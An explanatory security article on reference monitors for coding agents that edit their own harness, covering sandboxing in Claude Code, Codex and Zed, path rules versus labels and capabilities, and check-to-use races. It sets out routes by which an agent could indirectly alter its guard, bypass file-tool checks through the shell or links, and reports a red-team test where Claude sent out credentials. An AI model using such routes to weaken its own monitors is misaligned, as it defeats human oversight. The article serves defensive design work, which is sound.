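# Reference monitors for coding agents that modify their own code

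## What a reference monitor is, and why self-editing agents strain it

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every access by an untrusted program against a policy. It must also resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. The idea dates from 1972, when the United States Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. It is now relevant to coding agents, programs that use a large language model to read, write and run software. Some coding agents can edit the repository (the version-controlled folder of files) that holds their own program, including the code and settings that restrain them. Developers usually respond with a path rule, which allows or refuses access based on the name of a file or directory.

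### A small repository

A small invented repository shows where a path rule can fall short. It has five parts:

- `agent/` holds the agent's planning code, prompts and tools. The agent may edit all of it.
- `guard/` holds the code that decides whether an action may go ahead. A path rule refuses every write to this folder.
- `shared/` holds helper modules that both folders import, among them one that turns a file name into its full location on disk.
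- A settings file holds values that both folders read at start-up, including the list of protected folders.
- A build recipe names the libraries to install and the files that make up the running program.

The agent may also write to the last three, because ordinary work on `agent/` often requires changes there.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to speed up its file handling. The agent rewrites the location helper in `shared/` and drops an edge case that the old version covered. The guard calls the same helper before it checks its list, so it now returns a different result for some files. Nothing in `guard/` has changed, and the path rule has worked as intended. This is an indirect change, one that alters what protected code does without writing to the protected file. Shortening the list in the settings file or changing the build recipe to bring in a different library could have the same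 effect. The agent here was doing an ordinary task, but an agent following hostile instructions in a document it has read could use the same routes.

### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972, the Air Force also faced a threat from programs with legitimate access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's conclusions on how to protect a machine whose users could write and run their own programs. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer but did nothing about a hostile user who already had an account. The panel concluded that the mechanism controlling program execution had to limit each program to the references that an outside authority had approved for its user.

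The report's vocabulary is still in use. A subject is something that acts, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access: data, devices, programs and other subjects. A table with a row for each subject and a column for each object records which kinds of access the policy permits, such as reading, writing or executing. The reference monitor is the idea that every reference is checked against that table. Anderson called the hardware and software that does the checking a "reference validation mechanism", but it is now usually called a reference monitor too.

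Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysts to test completely. The report concludes from the second requirement that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and verifiable, which matters a good deal for coding agents. The same reasoning applies to the tools that produce the monitor. Compilers, which translate source code into a runnable program, must be certified to contain no hidden entry points, or someone must check their output independently. In the invented repository, this makes the build recipe suspect.

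The report tested a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell HIS 635, against these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, which worked on the user's behalf with that confinement mostly switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS itself could not serve as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Much of a coding agent's software similarly acts with broad rights on behalf of something that ought to have narrow ones.

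Anderson was also sceptical of break-in tests as evidence of safety. A team of testers can find flaws, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown. This is why the third requirement is that people can analyse the mechanism in full.

### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* presents eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four apply directly to an agent that edits code.

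Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of storing the results of earlier checks, which the system must update if someone's authority changes. A monitor that reads its settings only once, at start-up, provides little mediation if the agent could edit those settings beforehand.

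Least privilege means that each program runs with only the rights its job requires. For example, an agent rewording a prompt does not need write access to the build recipe.

Fail-safe defaults deny any access that isn't explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. The rule on `guard/` is a prohibition, since it closes one folder and leaves the rest of the workspace (the directory tree in which the agent may write) open.

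Economy of mechanism is the principle that a design should be small and simple. Unwanted access paths do not show up in normal use, so people have to find them by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only when the code is small.

Least common mechanism, another principle from the list, closely fits the `shared/` folder. The principle is that designers should minimise the mechanisms that several parties depend on, because each one is a possible channel between them.

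Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised the problem of indirection. To find out whether a user can get at a file, they wrote, one must ask whether he has access, whether he can change the record of who has access, whether he can change who may change that record, and so on. They saw no conceptual reason to separate direct from indirect access, but the mechanisms for controlling each were usually quite different. They conceded that their own treatment concentrated on direct access, and path rules have the same gap.

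### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything whose failure or alteration could break the security policy. "Trusted" here means that the policy relies on a component, so even a badly written module can belong to the base. In the invented repository, the base includes `guard/`, the helpers it imports, the settings it reads, the build recipe and the operating system. Most of the base lies outside the files that the path rule protects.

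Anderson's terms also apply to coding agents. A coding agent's harness is the software around a language model that runs the model's tool calls and applies permission rules.

| Term | Shared computer, 1972 | Coding agent | Invented repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user's program | The model, and any program its requests start | The agent |
| Object | Data, devices, other programs | Files, processes, network connections | All five parts |
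| Policy | The table of permitted accesses | Permission rules | The path rule and the list in the settings file |
| Monitor | Hardware and operating-system checks | The part of the harness that applies the rules, with any operating-system sandbox | `guard/` and whatever it depends on |

This mapping keeps the model outside the trusted base, but many agents don't. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), whose survey includes eleven attacks on real systems, points out that the model often becomes a central part of the base. If the only safeguard is that the model was trained or instructed never to do something, the guarantee is statistical. When a monitor refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1 per cent. The paper also questions whether the tool call is always the right place for a check,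 because conventional systems have several layers at which to enforce a policy, whereas an agent goes almost directly from a request in ordinary language to an action.

### What the harness does

A language model by itself produces only text, some of which the harness turns into actions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

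*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the current permissions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

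The harness checks permissions after the model requests an action and before the action runs. For a file edit, the harness can compare the file's path with its rules. For a command, it can examine the command's text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. The harness enforces these rules regardless of the model's instructions.

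Once a command has started, though, the program it launched can open files without making further tool calls, and a check on the command's text does not detect those accesses. Anthropic cautions that this kind of rule is not a security boundary around a program, and directs users to the sandbox, where the operating system limits what a process can read, write or reach. Bolin notes, however, that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from outside servers must supply their own protections.

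According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can use any command that its user could run. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program holds because of who runs it and can use on any object it can name.

Claude Code stores part of its permission policy in the repository, among the files the agent works on. When a user tells the program to stop asking about a certain command, it generally saves the new rule in a settings file at the repository's root. Teams can also share permission settings kept in the repository through version control. Claude Code treats the settings folder as a protected path, although one permission mode skips the prompt even for writes there. Organisations that want stricter control can use centrally managed settings, which a project's files cannot override.

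### Agents that edit themselves

A self-editing agent is an agent that may change the code, prompts, tools or settings of its own harness. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built an early self-editing agent, described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Their system keeps an archive of its past versions and their test scores. In each round, the best version so far studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code, which the system then tests. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the share of tasks solved rose from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The starting agent included an overseer, a separate model process that by default checked the agent's activity every 30 seconds and could cancel work. The overseer was meant to catch loops and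 drift rather than to control access, and Robeyns and colleagues let the agent rewrite the overseer's code along with its tools.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set a different limit on what the agent could modify. Their agent also rewrites its own repository, and its score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds. However, it could not change the outer process that maintains the archive and picks which version to modify next. The experiments ran in a sandbox under human oversight. Zhang and colleagues describe opening up the outer process to modification as future work.

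*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on both systems by letting agents learn from comparisons across several tasks and several lines of descent. Changing only the software around a small Qwen model raised its score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in various languages, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. Developers are unlikely to welcome a blanket ban on self-editing when it can produce gains of that size.

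Some designs permit much less self-modification. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent revises only its operating rules, and a new rule remains provisional until evidence from replays or trials supports it. Self-modification also occurs outside research prototypes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that leading coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code and configuration.

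### Where the difficulty lies

Let W be the set of objects the agent may change. Let M be the set of objects whose contents determine how the monitor answers a given request: its code, the modules it imports, the settings it reads and the tools that build it. Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement then demands that the two sets share no member:

W ∩ M = ∅

A path rule on `guard/` guarantees only that W contains nothing in that folder. The shared helpers, the settings file and the build recipe are in both W and M, so the requirement fails even though the rule holds.

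On a shared computer in 1972, an administrator could in principle keep user programs from changing the reference monitor by denying them write access to the operating system, which they had no legitimate reason to rewrite. A self-editing agent, however, is assigned to rewrite its harness, which usually contains the monitor, so the monitor's code or inputs may be among the things the agent is supposed to change. The developer has to exclude them from the task, move them out of the harness, or add some other check on changes to them.

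An intact monitor is still not sufficient. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) separates the protected effects that an action requests, Req(*a*), from the effects it actually produces when it runs in system state *S*, Eff(*S*, *a*). Approval means something only if the request covers everything that happens:

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

An agent that edits its own tools can break this condition without modifying the monitor. For example, the monitor may approve a call to save one file, but the rewritten tool saves that file and also alters another. The paper proposes an external monitor that the agent cannot modify, and it treats the model, its memory, its tools and any code it generates as potentially hostile. The monitor must still show that the condition holds after each change to a tool.

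### Functions before protections

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, argue that a coding agent is already a kind of operating system: it allocates the machine's resources, controls programs' access to them, and keeps records that shape later sessions. Agents acquired these functions within about three years, but without most of the matching protections that operating systems developed over five decades. Li and colleagues attribute this to different starting assumptions, since an operating system allows for hostile programs, whereas agent designers have treated the model as a cooperative component.

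To measure the gap, they took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Eleven were present in essentially the same form, 65 were missing, and 26 existed in a weakened form that depends on the model's compliance or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and analysing designs, so the totals are approximate. The evidence is firmer for the 25 mechanisms they tested experimentally, and those tests changed only two verdicts. In Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, a write that the file tool blocked could still go through the shell. This is a failure of complete mediation, and it can happen even when an agent isn't editing its own code.

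Li and colleagues also graded existing defences against Anderson's requirements. Rules written into the prompt met none of them. Tool-call checks that run outside the model did better, and Li and colleagues rated them tamper-proof. For a self-editing agent, that rating depends on whether the check's code and settings lie inside the workspace.

### Four designs and the case for review

Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to close the gap:

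- Path rules enforced by the operating system keep the check on names but apply it to every process the agent starts, rather than to individual tools.
- Protection of objects and authority replaces names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it, or with labels that stay with data when it moves; in *L3M* (2026), for instance, a tool that the agent writes for itself can reach only the capabilities the agent already held.
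- Judgement by observed effects lets a command run under observation and decides on the basis of what it did, not how it was worded.
- A fixed core places the monitor outside the agent's reach together with its dependency closure, meaning everything it imports, reads, or is built and run by, followed to the end of the chain.
- Review allows the agent to propose changes to sensitive code and has a person, a test or another model examine each one before it takes effect.

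These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether a path or the text of a command can show what an edit will do. Path rules require that it can for the files that matter, while judgement by effects assumes that it often can't. The second is who later runs what the agent wrote. A sandbox confines the processes inside it, but an editor extension or version-control helper outside may read the same files with the user's full rights. The third is whether review can catch what the rules miss. In the invented repository, that would depend on a reviewer of a faster location helper in `shared/` remembering that the guard calls it.

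## The case for path rules enforced by the operating system

The path rule on `guard/` applies only to requests that pass through the harness, so it doesn't cover files that a launched program opens directly. One remedy is to keep the rule based on path names but have the kernel enforce it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every attempt by a program to open a file. Claude Code, Codex and the agent built into the Zed code editor offer versions of this design.

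### The makers' argument

Claude Code at first allowed reads but relied on users to approve writes, shell commands and network access, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could write inside the workspace without asking but had no network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

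Kernel rules also hold when someone has persuaded the model to take a harmful action. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed routine set-up work with a request to send out stored credentials. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections could have stopped it.

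Established isolation tools held up across the company's products, but a network proxy that the company had written itself failed. This is another reason to rely on the kernel, which saves a developer from writing a new and less tested monitor.

Zed, the company behind the editor, argues that rules about commands cannot protect a folder as well as a sandbox can. If a rule bans one form of a command, an agent can still change the folder through a script or another program, whereas a sandbox blocks the write itself.

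Under the policy these makers recommend, the sandbox blocks every write outside the workspace unless someone has permitted it, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default. Inside the workspace, the agent may write anywhere except to a short list of sensitive paths. People can read both the list of permissions and the list of prohibitions, and an organisation can impose both on all its developers.

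### Matching the text of a path or command

In the simplest approach, the harness compares the text of a request with a pattern before anything runs. Claude Code applies its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules. Before applying them, according to Anthropic, it splits a compound command into parts and strips off certain wrappers, such as a program that only sets a time limit. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, but the command runs without a prompt only if every part has permission. If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks for approval.

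Its file rules are similarly cautious. An allow rule for `src` covers only the `src` folder at the top of the working directory, while a deny rule written the same way covers `src` folders at any depth.

Text matching lets the user refuse an action before it happens, and it catches many accidents. However, a rule matches only the forms of a command that its author anticipated, and Claude Code checks the files named in a command only if it recognises that command. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* treat deny rules on command text as guardrails against accidents, not as protection against a determined process.

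### Resolving the path to the real file

A file may be stored somewhere other than where its path suggests. For instance, the path may include a symbolic link, a small entry on disk that redirects to another location. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a path inside a permitted repository passes through such a link and ends in a payroll folder outside it. A check has to follow the link to the real file before it can reject this path, because the path's text alone looks acceptable.

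Anthropic learned the same rule from Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The software has to resolve links before it validates a path, because otherwise a link inside an authorised folder can point outside that folder.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks its rules against both the requested path and the path it resolves to. An allow rule takes effect only if both match, while a deny rule takes effect if either does. If the agent tries to edit a path that is itself a link, the editing tools reject the edit and direct the agent to the target. They also reject edits to paths they cannot resolve, for example because the links form a loop.

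Resolving a path before checking it ties a rule to a location on disk rather than to a particular spelling of the path. The rule still protects only the accesses that the harness makes or recognises, and the check can establish only where the path led at that moment.

### Enforcement by the kernel at the moment of access

With a sandbox, the kernel does the checking while the command runs. On Linux, all three products use Bubblewrap, which starts the command in a namespace, a private view of the system that the kernel maintains. The sandbox can make the whole disk read-only in that view except for the workspace. On macOS, the products use Apple's Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted operations.

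Every process that the command starts has the same limits. If a test suite launches a build tool that launches a script, the script gains no extra rights. Anthropic emphasises that the boundary holds whatever the model chose to run, even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. The main advance over the other two levels is that the wording of the command no longer affects the outcome.

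Files that do not yet exist need special treatment. On Linux, the Zed editor's sandbox fixes its restrictions when it starts. Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation warns that an agent with access to an ordinary folder could therefore create new version-control metadata there. Claude Code handles some of these cases by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at a protected path while a command runs.

The sandbox must also prevent a confined program from acting through an unconfined one. Programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, and a service that listens on one may have far wider rights than the agent. Zed stops sandboxed commands from opening these sockets, while Claude Code on Linux blocks them only with an optional filter.

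### Three products in late 2026

The three products share these mechanisms but differ in their defaults.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user or an administrator turns it on | On | On since version 1.14 |
| Where commands may write | Working directory, added directories, a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories; nowhere in read-only mode | Open project directories, a temporary location |
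| What stays closed inside | Claude Code's own settings, hooks and skills; editor settings; shell start-up files; Git hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | All Git metadata |
| Network | With the sandbox on, closed until someone approves a domain | Off | Closed until the user approves access |
| What the sandbox leaves out | File and web tools, hooks, local tool servers | Tools from outside servers | Editing tools, language servers, external agents, the ordinary terminal |

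Git is the version-control system most developers use. It runs programs called hooks automatically, for example before it records a change. A language server is a program that analyses code for an editor.

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. It does not run on native Windows. If it cannot start on another system, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, but administrators can make the program exit instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can request to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the permission mode determines who decides. A strict setting removes this option.

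One of Claude Code's two lists of protected paths belongs to its sandbox. This list applies to commands that are already running, and no allow rule can exempt a path from it. The only way to lift the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether, which a repository's own settings cannot do. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit the protected files could grant itself permissions, or add a hook that Claude Code would then run outside the sandbox. Protecting these files applies Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement to the harness.

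The other, less strict list belongs to the permission system and covers the file tools, which the sandbox does not cover. According to a table Anthropic published by September 2026, a write to one of these paths triggers a prompt in Manual mode, while in auto mode a separate model called a classifier decides. Anthropic says auto mode has since become the usual starting mode for interactive sessions. So on a typical new installation, the sandbox is off and the classifier decides whether the agent may change the harness's settings.

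Claude can already change the program it runs in by writing "mods" for its user, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. Anthropic notes that on a machine with no centrally managed settings and no team or enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. The folder where Claude saves its mods is on the permission system's protected list.

Codex has one setting for what a command can reach and another for when Codex must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends write access to the workspace if the folder is under version control and read-only access if it is not. Codex protects `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`, including everything inside them. If `.git` is a pointer to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too.

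Users can let a reviewer agent answer Codex's approval requests for them. The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and OpenAI says it does not enlarge the writable area or weaken the protected paths. A single option turns off both the sandbox and the approvals.

A newer Codex feature, which the UT Austin slides describe as a beta, lets users write named permission profiles. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that makes the workspace writable, keeps one folder inside it read-only, and blocks all access to files with a certain ending. A developer could use such a profile to close off `guard/` in the invented repository.

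Zed is the strictest of the three about Git. Users can approve a particular folder or even unrestricted writing, but neither approval gives a sandboxed command access to Git metadata. On native Windows, Zed can sandbox commands only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine. If Bubblewrap cannot create a sandbox on Linux, Zed may run the command without one and display a warning.

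Other harnesses vary more widely in their safety controls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, is at the minimal end and limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex is at the other end, with policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems.

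### Several names for one file

A path rule protects a file only when the file is accessed through a path the rule covers. Symbolic links are the familiar problem, but a file can also have a hard link, which is a second directory entry for the same data. Neither entry points to the other, so resolving one does not reveal the other. If a file in `guard/` also had an entry in `shared/`, a rule covering only `guard/` would not stop a write through `shared/` from changing the guard.

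Operating systems also add names for the same folder. On macOS, `/etc` and `/private/etc` are the same system folder. Anthropic records that before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule written for `/etc` did not apply when the agent used `/private/etc`. Mediation was therefore incomplete, in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, even though both names were legitimate and nobody had to create a link.

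People can also misread the rules. In Claude Code's file rules, a path that begins with a single slash starts from a folder associated with the settings file, but in the sandbox's settings it starts from the root of the disk. An administrator who copies a line from one to the other may protect the wrong folder.

### The gap between check and use

What a name refers to can also change over time. Let *r*(*n*, *t*) be the object that the name *n* leads to at time *t*. A monitor checks the name at *t*₁, and the system uses it at *t*₂. The check is valid only if

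*r*(*n*, *t*₁) = *r*(*n*, *t*₂)

If another process changes a link or renames a folder after the monitor approves a path but before the system opens it, the system opens a different object from the one the monitor approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Two older papers explain why the position of the check matters. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) draws on several rounds of work on a sandbox that intercepted system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Such a tool has to predict what the kernel will do with each request, so it needs an accurate model of the kernel's state and its rules for interpreting names. Garfinkel found that these tools model the kernel incorrectly, miss indirect routes to a resource, and are vulnerable to races in which the state changes after the check.

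Robert Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated attacks on three tools of this type. A wrapper is code placed around the kernel's handling of a system call. It reads and approves the arguments, such as a file name, and then the kernel reads them again. A second process or thread that shares the memory can change the arguments between these readings. The kernel then acts on a request that the wrapper never checked, even though the wrapper ran every time.

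Both papers favour a check inside the kernel, made once the kernel has determined which object the program will get. A harness that resolves a path and then calls the kernel to open it has the same weakness as the older tools. Claude Code reduces this weakness for its file tools by confirming, when it opens an approved file, that the path still leads to the approved location.

A kernel sandbox avoids the problem for accesses inside it, but the software that sets up the sandbox can still be vulnerable. Zed describes a case in which the user approves write access to a folder by name, and the editor passes that name to Bubblewrap a moment later. If a link replaces the folder in between, the sandbox makes a different location writable. The gap is usually a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

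To close the gap, Zed opens the file or folder when it validates a path and keeps the resulting file descriptor, the kernel's reference to something a process has opened. The descriptor identifies the inode, Linux's internal record of the file, so it still refers to the same inode even if the path later leads somewhere else. If the path no longer leads to the same inode when the sandbox starts, Zed refuses to run the command.

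Zed documents one exception to the fix. When Linux runs inside Windows and a project is on the Windows drive, Zed can hold the Linux record of a file, but this does not guarantee that the Windows file behind it stays the same. Zed's developers could not exploit this weakness in testing, but they found no documentation that rules out an exploit, so the editor warns the user. The fix works to the extent that the system can hold a reference to the object itself, and a path rule that needs such a reference is already somewhat like a capability.

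### One layer among several

Zed and Anthropic both treat the sandbox as one of several overlapping safeguards, an approach Zed calls defence in depth. Zed designed its sandbox to withstand a motivated attacker who controls the project's files, but acknowledges that both the operating system and its own code may contain bugs. Host tools such as language servers also remain outside the sandbox, where documented escapes have occurred. Anthropic wants limits on the environment to back up the model's training and the classifier. In auto mode, the classifier catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions before they run, so other safeguards have to contain the rest.

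This reply is reasonable if a failure in one layer leaves the others working, but that isn't always true of Claude Code's default setup. Anthropic notes that an allow rule matching a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox without a prompt. A broad text rule, which the user may have added only to avoid interruptions, can therefore remove the kernel's protection for that command.

The weakness arises because the harness runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that this privileged process decides for each command whether to confine it, and that a persuasive prompt or a tired user may lead it to make an exception. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no outside process could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because any failure of the machine made the product unusable, but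 it kept code execution inside.

### What the kernel enforces and what it leaves to configuration

Kernel-enforced path rules best meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor is always invoked. Any program inside the sandbox has to go through the kernel to write to a file, but configuration determines which processes are inside. The University of Vermont tells its users that a control on Claude Code's shell commands does not automatically cover its file tools. Running the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine puts both inside the same boundary. A self-editing agent needs this arrangement more than most because the ordinary sandbox leaves out the editing tools, which are the obvious way for the agent to change its harness.

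Tamper-proofing depends on where the policy is stored. A confined process normally cannot alter the kernel's restrictions on it, but it may be able to edit the settings that the harness uses to build the next sandbox. All three products therefore block changes to some of their own configuration or to the Git files that could run code. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code also ignores any setting in the repository's files that would loosen the sandbox, but only if an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. Otherwise, a repository can still supply some of the rules that govern work on it.

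The third requirement, that people can verify the whole mechanism, is the hardest to meet. The policy may be only a page long, and Anthropic has published the source code of its sandbox software so that outsiders can audit it. But the kernel that enforces the policy is far larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too big to verify in 1972. The makers rely instead on the years of attacks that these mechanisms have survived. Anderson regarded such evidence as weak, but it is better than any evidence available for a newly written monitor.

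Even a perfect kernel protects only the paths that people list. In the invented repository, it can keep every process out of `guard/`, but it has no record of the files elsewhere that the guard depends on. The developer could block access to those files too, but that would prevent much of the agent's ordinary work, and the developer would have to notice each new dependency as it appeared.

In September 2026, the protected paths in Anthropic's permission system covered Git, editor and package-manager configuration and Claude Code's usual settings. By November, Anthropic had added the folder for mods that Claude writes, the stored copy of an organisation's central settings, any settings file the user names at start-up, and the target file when a settings file is a link. Each of these could affect the harness's behaviour, and someone had to think of each one to add it.

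## The case for protecting objects and authority instead of names

Names do not reliably identify objects, so many security designers base protection on labels, which stay with a file under every name, or on capabilities, which a program must hold to reach an object at all. Both ideas are decades old, and the literature on capabilities also gives the most exact account of indirect changes.

### Domains and types

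The best-known use of labels is type enforcement. Morris (2007), an SELinux developer, wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that type enforcement was designed for integrity (protecting data against improper changes), whereas earlier military models had focused on secrecy. He cites a 1985 paper by Boebert and Kain for the design.

Under type enforcement, every running program belongs to a domain and every file has a type. A table lists what each domain may do to each type, and the reference monitor refuses anything the table leaves out. A second table lists which domains may start programs in which other domains. The 1985 design's example was printing classified documents, where every page had to carry its classification at the top and bottom before it reached a printer.

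| Program domain | Unmarked pages | Marked pages |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read and write | No access |
| Marking program | Read | Read and write |
| Printer driver | No access | Read |

User programs, even hostile ones, can write only unmarked pages, and the printer driver can read only marked ones, so nothing reaches the printer without going through the marking program. An analyst can establish this from the table alone, without reading any user program, but must still check that the marking program works correctly and that the driver doesn't alter the markings.

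A developer could arrange the invented repository in the same way. The agent would write files of a "proposed" type, a review program would read those and write "approved" files, and the guard could read only approved ones. The agent's new location helper would not affect the guard until it passed review, whichever folder it was in. This is stronger than the path rule on `guard/` because the table limits what the guard reads as well as what the agent writes.

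SELinux, which the US National Security Agency originally developed, applies type enforcement in the Linux kernel. Programs still use paths to find files, but the kernel decides whether to allow access based on the labels of the program and the file. A new file's label can depend on the process that created it, the folder it is in and the kind of file it is.

The main drawback is the administrative work. In *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX*, Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) called type enforcement flexible and strong, but reported that it took a lot of work to administer and that few organisations had adopted it.

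### The dispute between SELinux and AppArmor

AppArmor is another Linux security module, and its rules identify files by path. The SELinux developers strongly opposed adding it to the main Linux kernel. One of them, Stephen Smalley, said that they objected to "a technically unsound approach", not to competition, according to LWN's *The AppArmor debate begins*.

The argument for protecting paths starts with the fact that programs find files by name. Johansen (2007) points out in *AppArmor FAQ* that the login program expects `/etc/passwd` to hold a valid list of accounts, so whichever file has that name needs protection. People can also tell what a path rule permits by reading it. The rule can cover files that do not exist yet, and it can be changed without relabeling the disk.

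Gruenbacher (2007), another AppArmor developer, added that SELinux also depends on names. A trusted program assigns the first labels according to each file's path, so in a sense SELinux bases its decisions on the names files had when they were labeled.

Morris replied that a path does not reliably identify a file, because a link or a configuration error can make it lead elsewhere. Even ordinary Unix permissions belong to the file, not its path. He also observed that when programmers need to lock an object, they lock the object itself rather than the path to it.

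Smalley (2007) objected that AppArmor has no system-wide view of a file's policy. The rules that apply depend on which program opens the file and which name it uses. Gruenbacher answered that a global policy exists, but people have to work it out from all the rules together. He accepted that labels are better for formal analysis, but argued that AppArmor suits many common situations because it is easier to understand and manage.

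The two models behave differently when files change:

| Event | Path rules, as in AppArmor | Labels, as in SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or renames a file | The rules for the new name apply | The file keeps its label |
| A new file replaces an old one under the same name | The same rules apply at once | The new file has the label it received when created |
| One file has two names | Two policies may apply | One label applies under both names |
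| An administrator wants to treat two similar files differently | Edit the rules | Split the label, relabel the files and edit the policy |

Replacement is common in software work, because many editors save a file by writing a new one and giving it the old name. Path rules handle this automatically. SELinux needs a rule that gives the replacement the right label, and Smalley suggested that the kernel could consider a new file's name when choosing its label. When such a proposal came up again in 2010, a reader commenting on LWN's *Pathname-based hooks for SELinux?* argued that this would still not be path-based control, since the name stops mattering once the file is labeled.

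For a self-editing agent, labels have an advantage that the AppArmor developers' arguments don't address. A label can record that the agent created a file, and the policy can stop the guard's domain from reading any file with that label. A path rule confines the agent's process but leaves its output unmarked, so other programs, including host tools outside the sandbox, may open it without restriction. However, SELinux labels are not a complete record of origin. When a program writes to an existing file, the file keeps its old label unless the system also tracks how data flows between files.

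### Capabilities

The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, describes a model in which a program can start with a capability, obtain one by creating an object, or receive one from another program that already has it. The sender must also hold a capability for the recipient. No program can turn a name into a capability, so two unconnected groups of programs can never connect by themselves.

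Miller and Shapiro illustrate the benefit with two Unix programs that can copy a file. `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file its user might name. `cat` can receive two files that the user's command shell has already opened, so it needs access only to those two, although Unix still gives it all the user's rights.

Those surplus rights are ambient authority. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) stress that a program uses ambient authority without selecting it. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. In a capability system, a program must choose which authority to use for each access.

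### Hardy's confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong when a program cannot make that choice. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy changed only inessential details.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
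2. The staff modified the compiler to record which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to a file in the same directory.
3. So that the compiler could write the statistics, they gave it a licence to write to any file in its home directory.
4. The company's billing file was in that directory too. A user gave its name as the destination for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

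The compiler is the confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to specify to the operating system which party's authority to use.

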